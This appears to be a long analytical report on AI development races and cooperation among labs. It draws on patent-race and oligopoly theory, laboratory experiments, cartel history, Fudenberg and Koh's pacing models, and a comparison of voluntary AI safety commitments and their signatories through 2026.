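Extra teams do harm in this model because they usually bring the runner-up closer to the leader. Each of n teams gets a random capability between 0 and µ. These n capabilities divide the range into n + 1 gaps: one below the weakest team, one above the strongest and n − 1 between neighbours. All the gaps have the same average size, so the expected lead of the best team over the second best is

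µ / (n + 1).

Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the distribution of the lead has the same average. It also implies that the lead exceeds an amount d with probability (1 − d/µ)ⁿ. These are the results for µ = 1.

| Number of teams | Average lead | Chance of a lead under 0.1 | Chance of a lead over 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 19% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 27% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 41% | 8% |
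| 10 | 0.09 | 65% | 0.6% |

A ten-team race with a lead of 0.4 is therefore very rare if all ten teams are equally promising. In small fields, though, the number of teams is a poor predictor of how close the race is. A two-team race will be closer than a three-team race 40 percent of the time.

The risk also depends on which team is missing. Suppose three labs have capabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and enmity is still 0.5, so the risk is 80 percent. The risk stays the same if the weakest lab closes, but falls to zero if the runner-up closes, because the lead grows to 0.5. A shortage of researchers that only keeps out labs behind the runner-up would therefore not change the pressure on the leader.

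### Races for a patent

Economists have studied close races since the 1980s, mostly as contests between two firms for a patent. Their models describe speed and spending, so they apply to racing pressure but not directly to corner-cutting.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added uncertainty about technical progress and found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap between them shrinks. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) also found that both firms try harder once the follower catches up.

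*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) gives the clearest account of why. In one of its models, firms advance towards a patent in steps, and going faster costs more per step. Suppose the patent is worth 20 points. In each period, a firm can take one step for 1 point or two steps for 3 points, without seeing its rival's choice for that period. The table shows what happens when the leader has four steps left.

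| Gap between the firms | Leader | Follower | Time to finish | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes two steps | Also takes two steps | 2 periods | 12 |
| One step | Takes one step 75% of the time, otherwise two | Gives up 92% of the time, otherwise takes two steps | Varies | Varies |
| Two steps or more | Takes one step | Gives up | 4 periods | 4 |

A race between two firms is twice as fast and three times as expensive when they are level as when one has a large lead. A large lead ends the competition because the follower can't catch up before the leader responds. A larger prize makes level firms willing to start sprinting further from the finish, which is worrying for AI because the prize could be enormous.

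A follower keeps going only if it has some hope of overtaking the leader, which can come from a lucky breakthrough or from progress that the leader doesn't see in time. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) adds a risky move to its model, and a follower that isn't far behind stays in the contest hoping that the move will let it catch up. For an AI lab, such a move might be launching a model with little testing.

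People in laboratory experiments follow the theory only roughly. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people play 470 two-player races, choosing an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round. In the shorter races, average effort was 1.76 when players were level, 1.54 when ahead and 0.96 when behind. Followers therefore slowed down but often didn't give up. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2002 experiment by Zizzo, in which leaders invested no more than followers.

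### Competition and innovation in British industry

Evidence from actual firms also suggests that closeness matters. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited.

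Innovation first rose with competition and then fell, peaking at an average profit margin of about 5 percent. On the fitted curve, an industry with a 10 percent margin would produce about 36 percent fewer weighted patents than at the peak, and one with no margin would produce about 44 percent fewer. Innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, so Aghion and colleagues also used changes in competition that came from privatisations, the European single market and competition rulings, and still found an inverted U.

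They explain the curve with a model in which every industry has exactly two firms, so competition can become tougher without new rivals. If the firms are level, tougher competition lowers the profit from staying level, and both innovate more to get ahead. If one firm is behind, tougher competition lowers the profit it would make by catching up, so it innovates less. The data fit this account. Industries whose firms had similar productivity innovated more at every level of competition, and their curve was steeper.

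Patents measure innovation, not safety, so faster innovation in these industries doesn't show that firms cut corners on safety. The number of firms may also matter. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) describes the evidence on competition and innovation as mixed. It cites their earlier work with Blundell, which found that industries that became less concentrated or more open to imports later produced more innovations.

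### An experiment in which speed is dangerous

The human experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is closer to the AI case because going faster also increases the risk of losing everything. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each person ran a company that raced against one other company. A safe choice moved the company forward by one step, and an unsafe choice by one and a half.

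Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round. Each player got 1 point if both chose safely and 2 if both chose unsafely. A player who chose unsafely against a safe rival got 2.4 points, and the rival got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

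| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always choose safely | Expected points each if both always choose unsafely | Actual share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a pair could earn more than twice as much by always choosing the safe option as by always choosing the unsafe one. Players still took the unsafe option more than half the time. The lower risk of 10 percent made unsafe choices somewhat more common. A test of how willing players were to gamble didn't predict their choices.

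The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would choose unsafely. For a player who had just chosen safely and would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafely next, an unsafe move by the rival was associated with an increase in that chance to about 65 percent.

The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, being a full step behind was associated with a rise in the chance of an unsafe choice from 50 to about 57 percent. Falling that far behind takes two rounds in which only the rival chooses unsafely. The estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). By contrast, players who had just chosen unsafely tended to do so again more often when they were ahead. Averaged over all situations,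 followers showed no clear tendency to take more risks.

### The same race with AI models as players

Pham and colleagues had AI models play the same game. In two-player races, the share of unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people.

They also ran 180 races with three to five companies, using two small OpenAI models. In each race, copies of one model controlled all the companies.

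| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Results differed far more between models than between group sizes. The companies shared the same benefit in each round, so a larger group also changed the payoffs, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding rivals.

GPT-5-nano chose unsafely more often when its company was behind. It did so 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, 30 percent in the middle and 33 percent when last. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafely between 84 and 87 percent of the time in all of these positions.

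When the instructions described the company's executive as strongly risk-seeking, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, with 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for the company in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest that unsafe choices had put the leading companies ahead. The same problem affects any comparison of leaders and followers among real labs, since a lab may be ahead because it took more risks.

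The models may also not have understood the race. In a separate check, an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

### How labs react to each other

Labs seem to react to each other's releases, as OpenAI's quick update in the summer of 2024 suggests. But OpenAI may have had that model ready anyway, and a quick launch doesn't prove it skipped tests. Comparing how long labs test their models before and after a rival's release would be much more informative.

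A lab's safety policy can explicitly depend on what its competitors do. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI kept the option of adjusting its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

The number of capable rivals matters for a clause like this because any one of them could trigger it. If each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two rivals and 61 percent with nine. A small field is therefore an advantage here, even if the rivals are evenly matched.

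### Scarce researchers can keep labs level

A shortage of elite researchers may reduce the number of labs in the race and also bring them closer together. Researchers take methods with them when they change employers, so if every lab hires from the same small group, no lab can keep a method to itself for long. Scarcity might then reduce the field from ten labs to three but leave those three evenly matched. The race model gives little reason to think that would be safer, which is a serious problem for the scarcity argument.

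In Aghion and colleagues' model, a follower can also sometimes copy the leader for free. Suppose a leader's profit is half of the industry's sales and level firms make no profit. Without free copying, the two firms are level 17 percent of the time, and each innovates once a year on average while they are level. If free copying lets a follower catch up once every two years on average, the firms are level 35 percent of the time, but each innovates only 0.62 times a year while they are level. Copying makes close races more common, but it also makes them less intense because a lead is worth less when it won't last.

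Movement between labs could also widen the gap between them, if the best researchers all go to the leader. Engineers have been much more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, so hiring doesn't always keep labs level.

One argument for a small field is that a few level labs can watch each other and respond. The human experiment gives this some support, because people were more likely to choose safely after their rival had done so. A lab with two rivals can make its restraint depend on theirs, but if it has nine, at least one may always be racing. Aghion and colleagues also assume that only level firms can collude. In their model, when copying is impossible, level firms that share the market peacefully innovate about 29 percent more slowly than those that compete away all their profits.

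But cooperation between level rivals may not last. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate at first than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. Labs that think a decisive breakthrough is near might stop cooperating too.

Monitoring a rival's progress isn't enough to stop a race between evenly matched firms either. In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, faster information about a rival's progress makes a follower give up sooner, because it can no longer catch up unseen, but firms that are exactly level still race. They would hold back only if each expected the other to reciprocate and expected the contest to last long enough for mutual restraint to be worth more than winning now.

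## How many rivals can keep an agreement, according to oligopoly theory?

Two firms can sometimes restrain each other without a formal agreement, and about four can do so if they can sign a binding one. Larger groups usually need an organisation that gathers information and settles disputes. These rough lessons come from oligopoly theory, the economics of industries with only a few sellers, and from the history of cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high. The lessons apply only partly to AI, and an agreement among any number of labs is harder to keep when the race may soon end.

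### A gain now against losses later

If rivals meet only once, each does best by cheating. Repetition can change this, because a firm that cheats today may lose the benefits of cooperation later.

Suppose n identical firms agree on a high price and share a profit of 100 points in every period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others wins all the customers and takes nearly the whole 100 points for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a point that arrives next period. Keeping the agreement is worth

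100/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 100 / (n(1 − δ)).

This is at least as much as the 100 points from cheating if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The critical discount factor is the lowest weight on future gains at which every member prefers keeping an agreement to breaking it. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) explains that this threshold rises with the number of firms because an extra firm shrinks everyone's share of the cooperative profit but leaves the reward for cheating unchanged.

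The effect is weaker if firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price, because a firm that cheats can't take the whole market and firms still earn something after the agreement collapses. With two firms and linear demand, each earns 50 points per period by cooperating, 56 in the period when it cheats and 44 in every period after that. With n firms and the same type of demand, the critical discount factor is (n + 1)² / ((n + 1)² + 4n).

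| Firms | Critical factor, price competition | Critical factor, quantity competition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Agreements are therefore easier to keep with fewer firms, as stated in claim 4. But the group doesn't have to be very small if the firms are patient. With a discount factor of 0.95, even 20 firms could keep a price agreement. Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because firms that expect each other to cheat will still cheat.

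### A race that might end

Firms value future profits less if the race may end before they earn them. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each period. The effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is high enough for four firms competing on price to keep an agreement, but not five. If the chance of ending is 40 percent, the effective factor is 0.57, which is high enough for only two. If the chance is above about 47 percent, even two firms can't keep the agreement.

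A "period" here is the time rivals take to notice cheating and respond, so faster detection makes an agreement easier to keep. Halving that time in the 20 percent example would raise the effective factor to about 0.87 and allow seven firms to keep the agreement instead of four.

Firms find it harder to keep an agreement if they know exactly when the race will end. In the last period they have no future cooperation to lose, so they all cheat. Because they expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the period before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the agreement fails from the start.

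A decisive win makes cheating even more tempting, because the losers can't punish the winner afterwards. Suppose the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each period, and the winner then gets an extra prize. Firms that behave alike have equal chances of winning, but a firm that cheats is certain to win if the race ends in that period. A prize of 28 points is enough to break an agreement among four firms, while breaking one between two firms takes about 1,080 points, or nearly 11 times the industry's profit in one period. An agreement in a very small field can therefore survive a much larger prize, although the prize for AI that can do most human work might exceed even the higher figure.

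### Noticing a cheat

These calculations assume that everybody notices cheating. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that detecting it is the main difficulty. A secret price cut is profitable, so firms must enforce their agreement, which mostly means detecting cuts. Firms usually have to infer a price cut from customers who leave, but customers also leave for other reasons.

*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares detecting cheating to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but one who expects to lose 300 out of 1,000 and loses 400 should suspect the die. AI labs would have few releases to judge by, and a rival that releases one unexpectedly strong model may have broken a speed limit or found a better method.

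Stigler calculated how much business a cheating firm could take before its rivals became suspicious. In a market with 100 large customers, each with a 95 percent chance of staying with its usual supplier, the firm could take about 4 percent of its normal sales from each rival. It would gain 17 percent in extra sales with four rivals and 38 percent with nine. The total gain from cheating therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of rivals, even if each watches just as carefully.

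Secrets that involve many people are harder to keep. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of discovering each secret discount, it has a 63 percent chance of discovering at least one out of 100. For the same reason, a lab could hide a small experiment more easily than a training run that hundreds of employees and suppliers knew about.

### Joining or staying outside

A firm can also stay out of the agreement. In Selten's *A simple model of imperfect competition* (1973), firms first decide whether to take part in cartel bargaining. Those that do can agree on production quotas, and every firm then chooses its output, as Selten explained in his Nobel lecture. Selten derives cooperation in small groups rather than assuming it. The paper's subtitle gives the boundary, with four firms counted as few and six as many.

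A simplified version of the calculation, with straight-line demand and binding quotas, gives nearly the same boundary. If all the firms join, they split 100 points of profit equally. If one stays out while the others commit to quotas, the outsider earns 25 points, however many firms there are. With three firms, each would earn 33 points inside the cartel, so a firm joins. With four, it earns 25 either way. With five, it would earn only 20 inside, so it prefers to stay out.

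The table shows which cartels are stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A firm that is indifferent is assumed to join.

| Firms | Members of the stable cartel | Points per member | Points per outsider | Points per firm without a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 33.3 | – | 25.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 25.0 | – | 16.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 8.3 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
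| 10 | 6 | 3.33 | 4.00 | 3.31 |

With ten firms, six still form a cartel, but each member gains less than 1 percent from it because the four outsiders expand their output. An agreement can therefore have many signatories and achieve almost nothing. If a six-month halt in AI development needs about six developers, that is already enough for some to do better by staying out.

Scott Barrett's 1994 theory of environmental treaties applies the same test to countries. No world government can force a country to join a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing. Barrett found that such treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation would add little to what countries do anyway. When the potential gains are large, staying out and benefiting from others' effort is usually too attractive.

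Suppose one unit of restraint by any AI lab is worth 1 point to every lab, and a lab loses q²/2 points by exercising q units of restraint. A lab on its own chooses 1 unit. Members of a coalition take each other's benefits into account, so in a coalition of three, each chooses 3 units. A fourth member would gain by leaving, so the stable coalition has three members, however many other labs there are.

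With three labs, all of them join and the agreement achieves as much restraint as it could. With ten labs, only three join, and the ten labs together provide 16 units of restraint, compared with 10 without an agreement and 100 if all ten joined. Each member gets 11.5 points and each outsider gets 15.5, but each lab would get 50 if all ten joined.

Outsiders may do more damage in AI than in this example, where they only fail to contribute. An AI developer outside an agreement could overtake the members and win the prize. If the danger depends mainly on the most advanced model in existence, a single capable outsider could also cancel most of the agreement's benefit. Members can discourage staying outside by penalising it, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade restrictions. For AI, the penalty might be losing access to chips or cloud computing.

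### What people do in experiments

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier experiments and reports new ones in which two to five firms chose how much to produce. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three produced about as much as the Nash equilibrium predicts, and groups of four or five never colluded.

Practice doesn't seem to help larger groups much. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran an experiment for 1,200 periods, pairs gradually became more collusive, but no group of four colluded permanently. Selten's boundary is probably higher than the experimental one because firms in his model can commit to quotas, while firms in these experiments had to rely on each other's goodwill.

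Communication might also raise the number of rivals that can keep an agreement. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites a study in which, without communication, collusion increased as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Leaders of AI labs can talk to each other, so the experiments may understate how many of them could cooperate.

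### How long cartels last and why they fail

Real cartels often last longer than the experiments suggest. Across the samples that Levenstein and Suslow compared, the average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while others lasted for decades. The samples aren't random, because several include only cartels that prosecutors caught.

The number of members is a poor guide to how long a cartel lasts. In one American sample, 52 percent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 percent of larger ones. But another American study found that cartels lasted longer in more concentrated industries. Prosecutors may catch large cartels more easily, which would distort the comparison. A successful cartel can also increase the number of firms by keeping weak ones in business.

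Among the international cartels that Levenstein and Suslow examined, an industry association or a government played a key part in running every agreement with more than about six members. A cartel's market share seems to matter more consistently than its number of members. Three of the studies Levenstein and Suslow cite found that cartels lasted longer when their members controlled more of the market.

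Cheating caused fewer cartel failures than Stigler's theory suggests. In 19 case studies covering 50 cartels, new competitors caused just over a third of the breakdowns, bargaining problems about a quarter, and cheating less than a tenth. In four other samples of 23 to 71 cartels each, cheating and internal disagreement together accounted for between 24 and 59 percent of breakdowns, so the exact share due to cheating is uncertain. But new competitors and bargaining problems are clearly serious threats even to cartels that can police their members.

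Successful cartels invested in monitoring. Members of the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s shared monthly sales figures, and a company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less than its quota. A later study by Levenstein and Suslow, *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, although retaliation may partly be a sign of existing trouble.

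### Two labs and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh apply this kind of reasoning to AI. Two firms choose how fast to develop their models, from zero (a pause) to one (racing at full speed), and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is slower than racing, and sets a safety threshold. A disaster can occur only while the most capable model is above this threshold. It can then occur at any time, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

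A firm's profit grows at rate α while it races and shrinks at the smaller rate β while its rival races. Let λ be the rate at which disasters arrive above the threshold, which for simplicity stays the same however far above it the firms go. Three outcomes are possible from a level start at the threshold:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. The extra growth from racing together is worth more to them than the safety of pacing.
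- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't. A firm slightly ahead would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that always races.

Suppose α is 30 percent a year, β is 20 percent and safety research moves at half the speed of racing. The firms race if the disaster rate is below 5 percent a year, and racing is no longer an equilibrium if the rate is above 15 percent. If safety research sped up to three quarters of racing speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5 and 7.5 percent. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms give up less by waiting for that research.

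In the middle range, a firm can't bring about the better outcome just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced. If the rival is willing to pace, the leader waits for it to catch up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research.

This works only if the frontier isn't already too far above the threshold. If it is, waiting for safety research would take so long that the firms prefer to keep racing despite the danger. An agreement may therefore become harder to reach the longer the firms delay it.

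A firm whose progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 12 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive.

| Disaster rate per year | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | About 8 months |
| 6% | About 17 months |
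| 10% | Almost 8 years |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. When the danger is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive a delay of any length. So people who think AI is extremely dangerous, and that the labs know it, have less reason to worry about secrecy than people who think the risk is moderate.

A companion model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) bears more directly on the number of labs. In it, firms can't restart once they have stopped. If every firm immediately sees when another stops, and all of them know that the others are rational, the race ends by a definite point. The argument works for any number of firms. The last firm still racing would choose to stop, so the second-to-last knows that its own stop will end the race, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

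This is the best theoretical case against claim 4, but it requires perfect information and complete trust. In the two-firm version, if news of a stop travels too slowly, a race to disaster becomes self-sustaining. It is also the only outcome if each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. More rivals would probably make trust harder. If a lab has nine rivals and is 90 percent sure of each one, independently, it can be only 39 percent sure of them all.

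Better monitoring can at first make firms less likely to stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection means a firm loses less by continuing until it sees the other stop. If both wait, neither stops. Detection has to become faster still before stopping early is worthwhile again.

### From prices to safety

Safety work would be much harder for labs to monitor than prices are for cartels. Customers know what they paid, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab tested a model carefully. Stigler thought that fixed market shares, combined with inspection of output, were probably the most efficient way to prevent secret price cuts. The closest equivalent for AI may be a limit on training compute, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge safety effort. But it would miss progress from better methods.

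Inequality between labs also makes an agreement harder to keep. Under price competition, a firm with a share s of the cooperative profit keeps the agreement only if its discount factor is at least 1 − s. If three firms have shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the smallest needs a discount factor of 0.90, the same as each of ten equal firms. The larger firms could give it a bigger share, but they would have to agree on how much, and bargaining problems ended many cartels.

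A weaker lab may also have more reason to keep racing. In one outcome of the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leading country pauses because it fears catastrophe, while a weaker rival, seeing a small chance of overtaking it, keeps racing. An agreement among AI labs could fail in the same way even if the leader were sincere.

A safety agreement differs from a price cartel mainly because a lab that breaks it shares in the danger it creates. Suppose labs repeat the earlier choice between racing and pacing, in which racing gains a lab 3 points but causes 4 points of damage, and that if one lab races, all the others race from then on. Adding labs can make the agreement easier or harder to keep, depending on how the damage spreads.

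| Labs | Critical factor if all labs split the 4 points | Critical factor if every lab loses 2 points per racing lab |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.06 |

A larger field makes the agreement harder to keep when labs split a fixed amount of damage, though the critical factor never exceeds 0.75. If each racing lab instead adds the same amount of harm to everyone, a larger field makes the agreement easier to keep, because a race among ten labs would be so destructive that no lab wants to start one. This second case fits a catastrophe that would ruin every lab. Even then, the labs have to recruit every capable rival and notice when one cheats, and both get harder as the field grows.

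It also relies on a threat that labs might not carry out. A price war costs a cartel money, but racing in response to a cheat would also endanger the labs that retaliate. It would be safer to use a penalty closer to the citric acid cartel's, such as making a lab that exceeds its compute limit hand over some of its capacity to the others. This would let labs punish a cheat without restarting the race, though competition law might block such a deal.

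## Who signed the voluntary safety commitments, and what did they promise?

AI developers have made at least seven joint safety commitments since July 2023. The commitments with the fewest signatories mostly don't contain the strongest promises, contrary to what we would expect if smaller groups find it easier to agree on restraint (claim 4).

| Commitment | Companies | Strongest promise | Who checks | Penalty |
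|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models before release, partly with outside experts | Nobody | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | 4, later 6 | Share safety methods and warnings | The members | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Don't develop or release a model whose risks exceed a set limit | Each company, with some publication | None |
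| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 | Keep a safety team and test models for dangers | Mainly the companies | None |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | More than 25 | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | The European AI Office | Fines under EU law |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | 6 | Have outside auditors assess safety controls | Auditors that the companies hire | None |
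| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 | Build in ways to shut models down | No set procedure | None |

The first signatories of the 2023 White House commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models, protect unreleased ones from theft, and publish what each model could and couldn't do. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then available, so a model that only matched the leading ones was exempt.

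Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body open only to companies that build frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum mostly works on shared safety methods, and in March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

Companies made the Seoul commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain. Each promised to publish a safety policy defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. This is the strongest promise in any of the purely voluntary texts, but each company sets its own limit.

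Seventeen Chinese companies made their commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that these commitments overlap considerably with those made in Seoul, for instance on testing and transparency.

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but obeying the AI Act, the law behind it, is mandatory. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it obeys the Act, while one that refuses has to satisfy the European AI Office in some other way. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, so it requires nothing of many of the signatories,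 which are small firms.

Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with a common responsibility to build AI that is safe and widely available. Government.nl's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The safety group that criticised the call is CeSIA, a French organisation.

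### Which contenders signed

The widest count for December 2026 includes 11 possible contenders: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Amazon and Mistral. The next table compares those 11 companies with all seven lists, including later additions.

| Commitment | Signed, of the 11 | Important absences |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 5 | SpaceXAI, every Chinese developer |
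| Frontier Model Forum | 5 | SpaceXAI, every Chinese developer |
| Seoul, 2024 | 8 | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| Chinese commitments, 2024 | At least 3 | Every American developer |
| EU code, 2025 | 6 | Meta, every Chinese developer |
| White House accord, 2026 | 5 | Amazon, Mistral, every Chinese developer |
| Paris Call, 2026 | At least 3 | Google, Meta |

Faulting the early lists for these absences is a little unfair. In July 2023, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Moonshot were only months old, and every Western developer near the frontier had signed the White House commitments. The absences became important as the field changed, and the 2023 text did not require newcomers to join.

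SpaceXAI counts as a signatory of the EU code although it accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused the whole code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (by then part of SpaceX) and Nvidia. All but Nvidia are contenders. Nvidia trains some models, but it mainly makes chips and supplies most of the other signatories. The five contenders include all three leaders and every American developer that is probably within six months of the frontier. Moonshot, the sixth developer within that limit, did not sign.

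Nvidia could matter a great deal to an agreement with penalties, because losing access to chips would hurt most developers badly. The accord gives it no such role, only the same duties as the other five.

Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code. Both had people at the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but neither signed it, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

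### Many signatures or a demanding promise

A commitment's breadth is how many developers sign it, and its depth is how much it makes them change. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against judging treaties by how well countries obey them. Countries choose which treaties to sign and prefer those that require little. High compliance may therefore mean only that a treaty required what its members would have done anyway. Similarly, a lab that already tests each model for six weeks can keep a promise to test for four without changing anything.

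They also argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. The earlier example of labs choosing how much restraint to exercise gives a sense of the size of this effect. There, each unit of restraint was worth 1 point to every lab, q units cost a lab q²/2 points, and a lab on its own chose 1 unit. If a lab promises q units and secretly goes back to 1, it gains

(q − 1)² / 2.

The lab would gain half a point by breaking a promise of 2 units, 2 points by breaking a promise of 3, and 8 points by breaking a promise of 5. Doubling how far a promise goes beyond what the lab would do anyway quadruples the penalty needed to enforce it.

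The more a common rule requires, the fewer developers will sign it. Suppose six developers test new models for 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 weeks before release. Each would sign a common rule that requires up to twice its current testing time.

| Weeks required | Developers that sign | Extra testing by all signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 weeks |
| 2 | 5 | 1 week |
| 4 | 4 | 3 weeks |
| 6 | 3 | 6 weeks |
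| 8 | 2 | 7 weeks |
| 10 | 1 | 5 weeks |

All six developers sign the one-week rule and comply with it, but five of them do nothing new. The eight-week rule adds 14 times as much testing, even though only two developers sign it. But it doesn't change what the least careful developers do, and if most of the danger comes from them, the one-week rule might still do more good.

Michael Gilligan showed in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the conflict largely disappears if members can promise different amounts. In the example, all six developers would sign if each promised its own maximum, and together they would add 15.5 weeks. The Seoul commitments work roughly like this, which helps explain how 16 companies could sign such a strong text. But a company that writes its own promise can promise just what it already does.

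### What the companies kept

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments using a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. They gave credit only for behaviour that companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple scored about 13 percent.

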